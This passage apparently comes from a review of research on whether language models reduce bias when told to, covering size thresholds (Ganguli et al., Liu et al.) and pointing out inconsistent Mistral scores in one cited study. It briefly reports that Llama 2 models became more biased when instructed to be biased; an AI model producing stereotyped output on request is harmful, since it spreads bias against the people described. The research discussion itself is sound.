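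Mistral's gain from examples may have been larger than reported. In the main results, it scores 0.24 without examples, and its scores for the five values range from 0.13 to 0.28, so the average cannot be 0.34. Starting from 0.24, the gain would be 0.17, more than three times Mixtral's. But the 0.24 figure is doubtful too. Mistral's fairness score is 0.09 on both everyday and political comments but 0.25 on all comments together, which is impossible if the figures come from the same run.

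The small model therefore gained more from examples, but how much more is uncertain, and one pair of models cannot establish a rule. Even with 12 examples, Mistral scored slightly lower than it did with the double prompt and no examples. Much of the benefit of examples may have come from making a complicated instruction easier to follow, and simplifying the instruction could also do that. Capable chat models have less trouble with instructions, which would fit the small gains Thomas and colleagues measured for them on ETHICS.

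### Size thresholds for moral self-correction

Some researchers once thought that models below a certain size could not respond to moral instructions. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested whether chat models become less biased when told to avoid bias. They used Anthropic models with 810 million to 175 billion weights and concluded that this ability emerges at 22 billion.

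Their three tests support that figure to different degrees. One uses questions that the text does not answer, such as whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable using a phone. A biased model picks the grandfather. At 175 billion weights, an instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced the bias score by about 43%, and by about 84% when the model also reasoned first. Models below 22 billion weights showed almost no bias even without the instruction, so this test could not show whether they were able to correct it.

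A pronoun test gives better evidence. The models filled in "his", "her" or "their" in sentences about people in various jobs. At every size, their use of "her" had a correlation of about 0.6 with the real share of women in each job. The instruction weakened this correlation only in models with at least 22 billion weights. In a third test, about admitting students to a law class, the instruction began to make a difference only at 52 billion.

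In *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024) lowered the threshold to 3.8 billion weights. They ran the pronoun test and four categories of the stereotype questions on seven models with 355 million to 70 billion weights. All the models with at least 3.8 billion weights became less biased when told to, while a model with one billion did not improve and sometimes got worse. The 3.8-billion-weight model, Microsoft's Phi-3, beat even the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on the stereotype questions. They attribute much of Phi-3's performance to its safety training.

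The new figure is also only a rough threshold, because the models came from four different families and none had between 1 billion and 3.8 billion weights. A well-trained model with 2 billion weights might have passed.

These experiments also test instruction-following more than moral judgement. In the pronoun test, Liu, Xue and colleagues counted any answer beginning with "they", "their" or "them" as fair. When instructed to use "they", every model with at least 3.8 billion weights got a perfect score. When instructed to be biased, the Llama 2 models with seven and 70 billion weights became more biased on every test, although a model that understood why stereotyping is wrong might have refused.

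Later studies mostly treat self-correction as a shallow effect of the prompt. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) reports that models were not sensitive to moral differences and used outside feedback poorly. *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) traces the ability to shortcuts in the wording of training texts and reports that it transfers poorly between models of different sizes. *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2025) measures how self-correction prompts shift the internal signals of six models. Adding the same shift directly, without the prompt, could change the models' behaviour more than the prompt did.

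The two smallest models that Liu, Xue and colleagues tested, both versions of GPT-2 with fewer than a billion weights, could not answer in the required form, and their fairness scores were close to zero. Lin and colleagues do not report how often their models gave usable answers, so non-answers may also explain part of their smallest models' lower scores.
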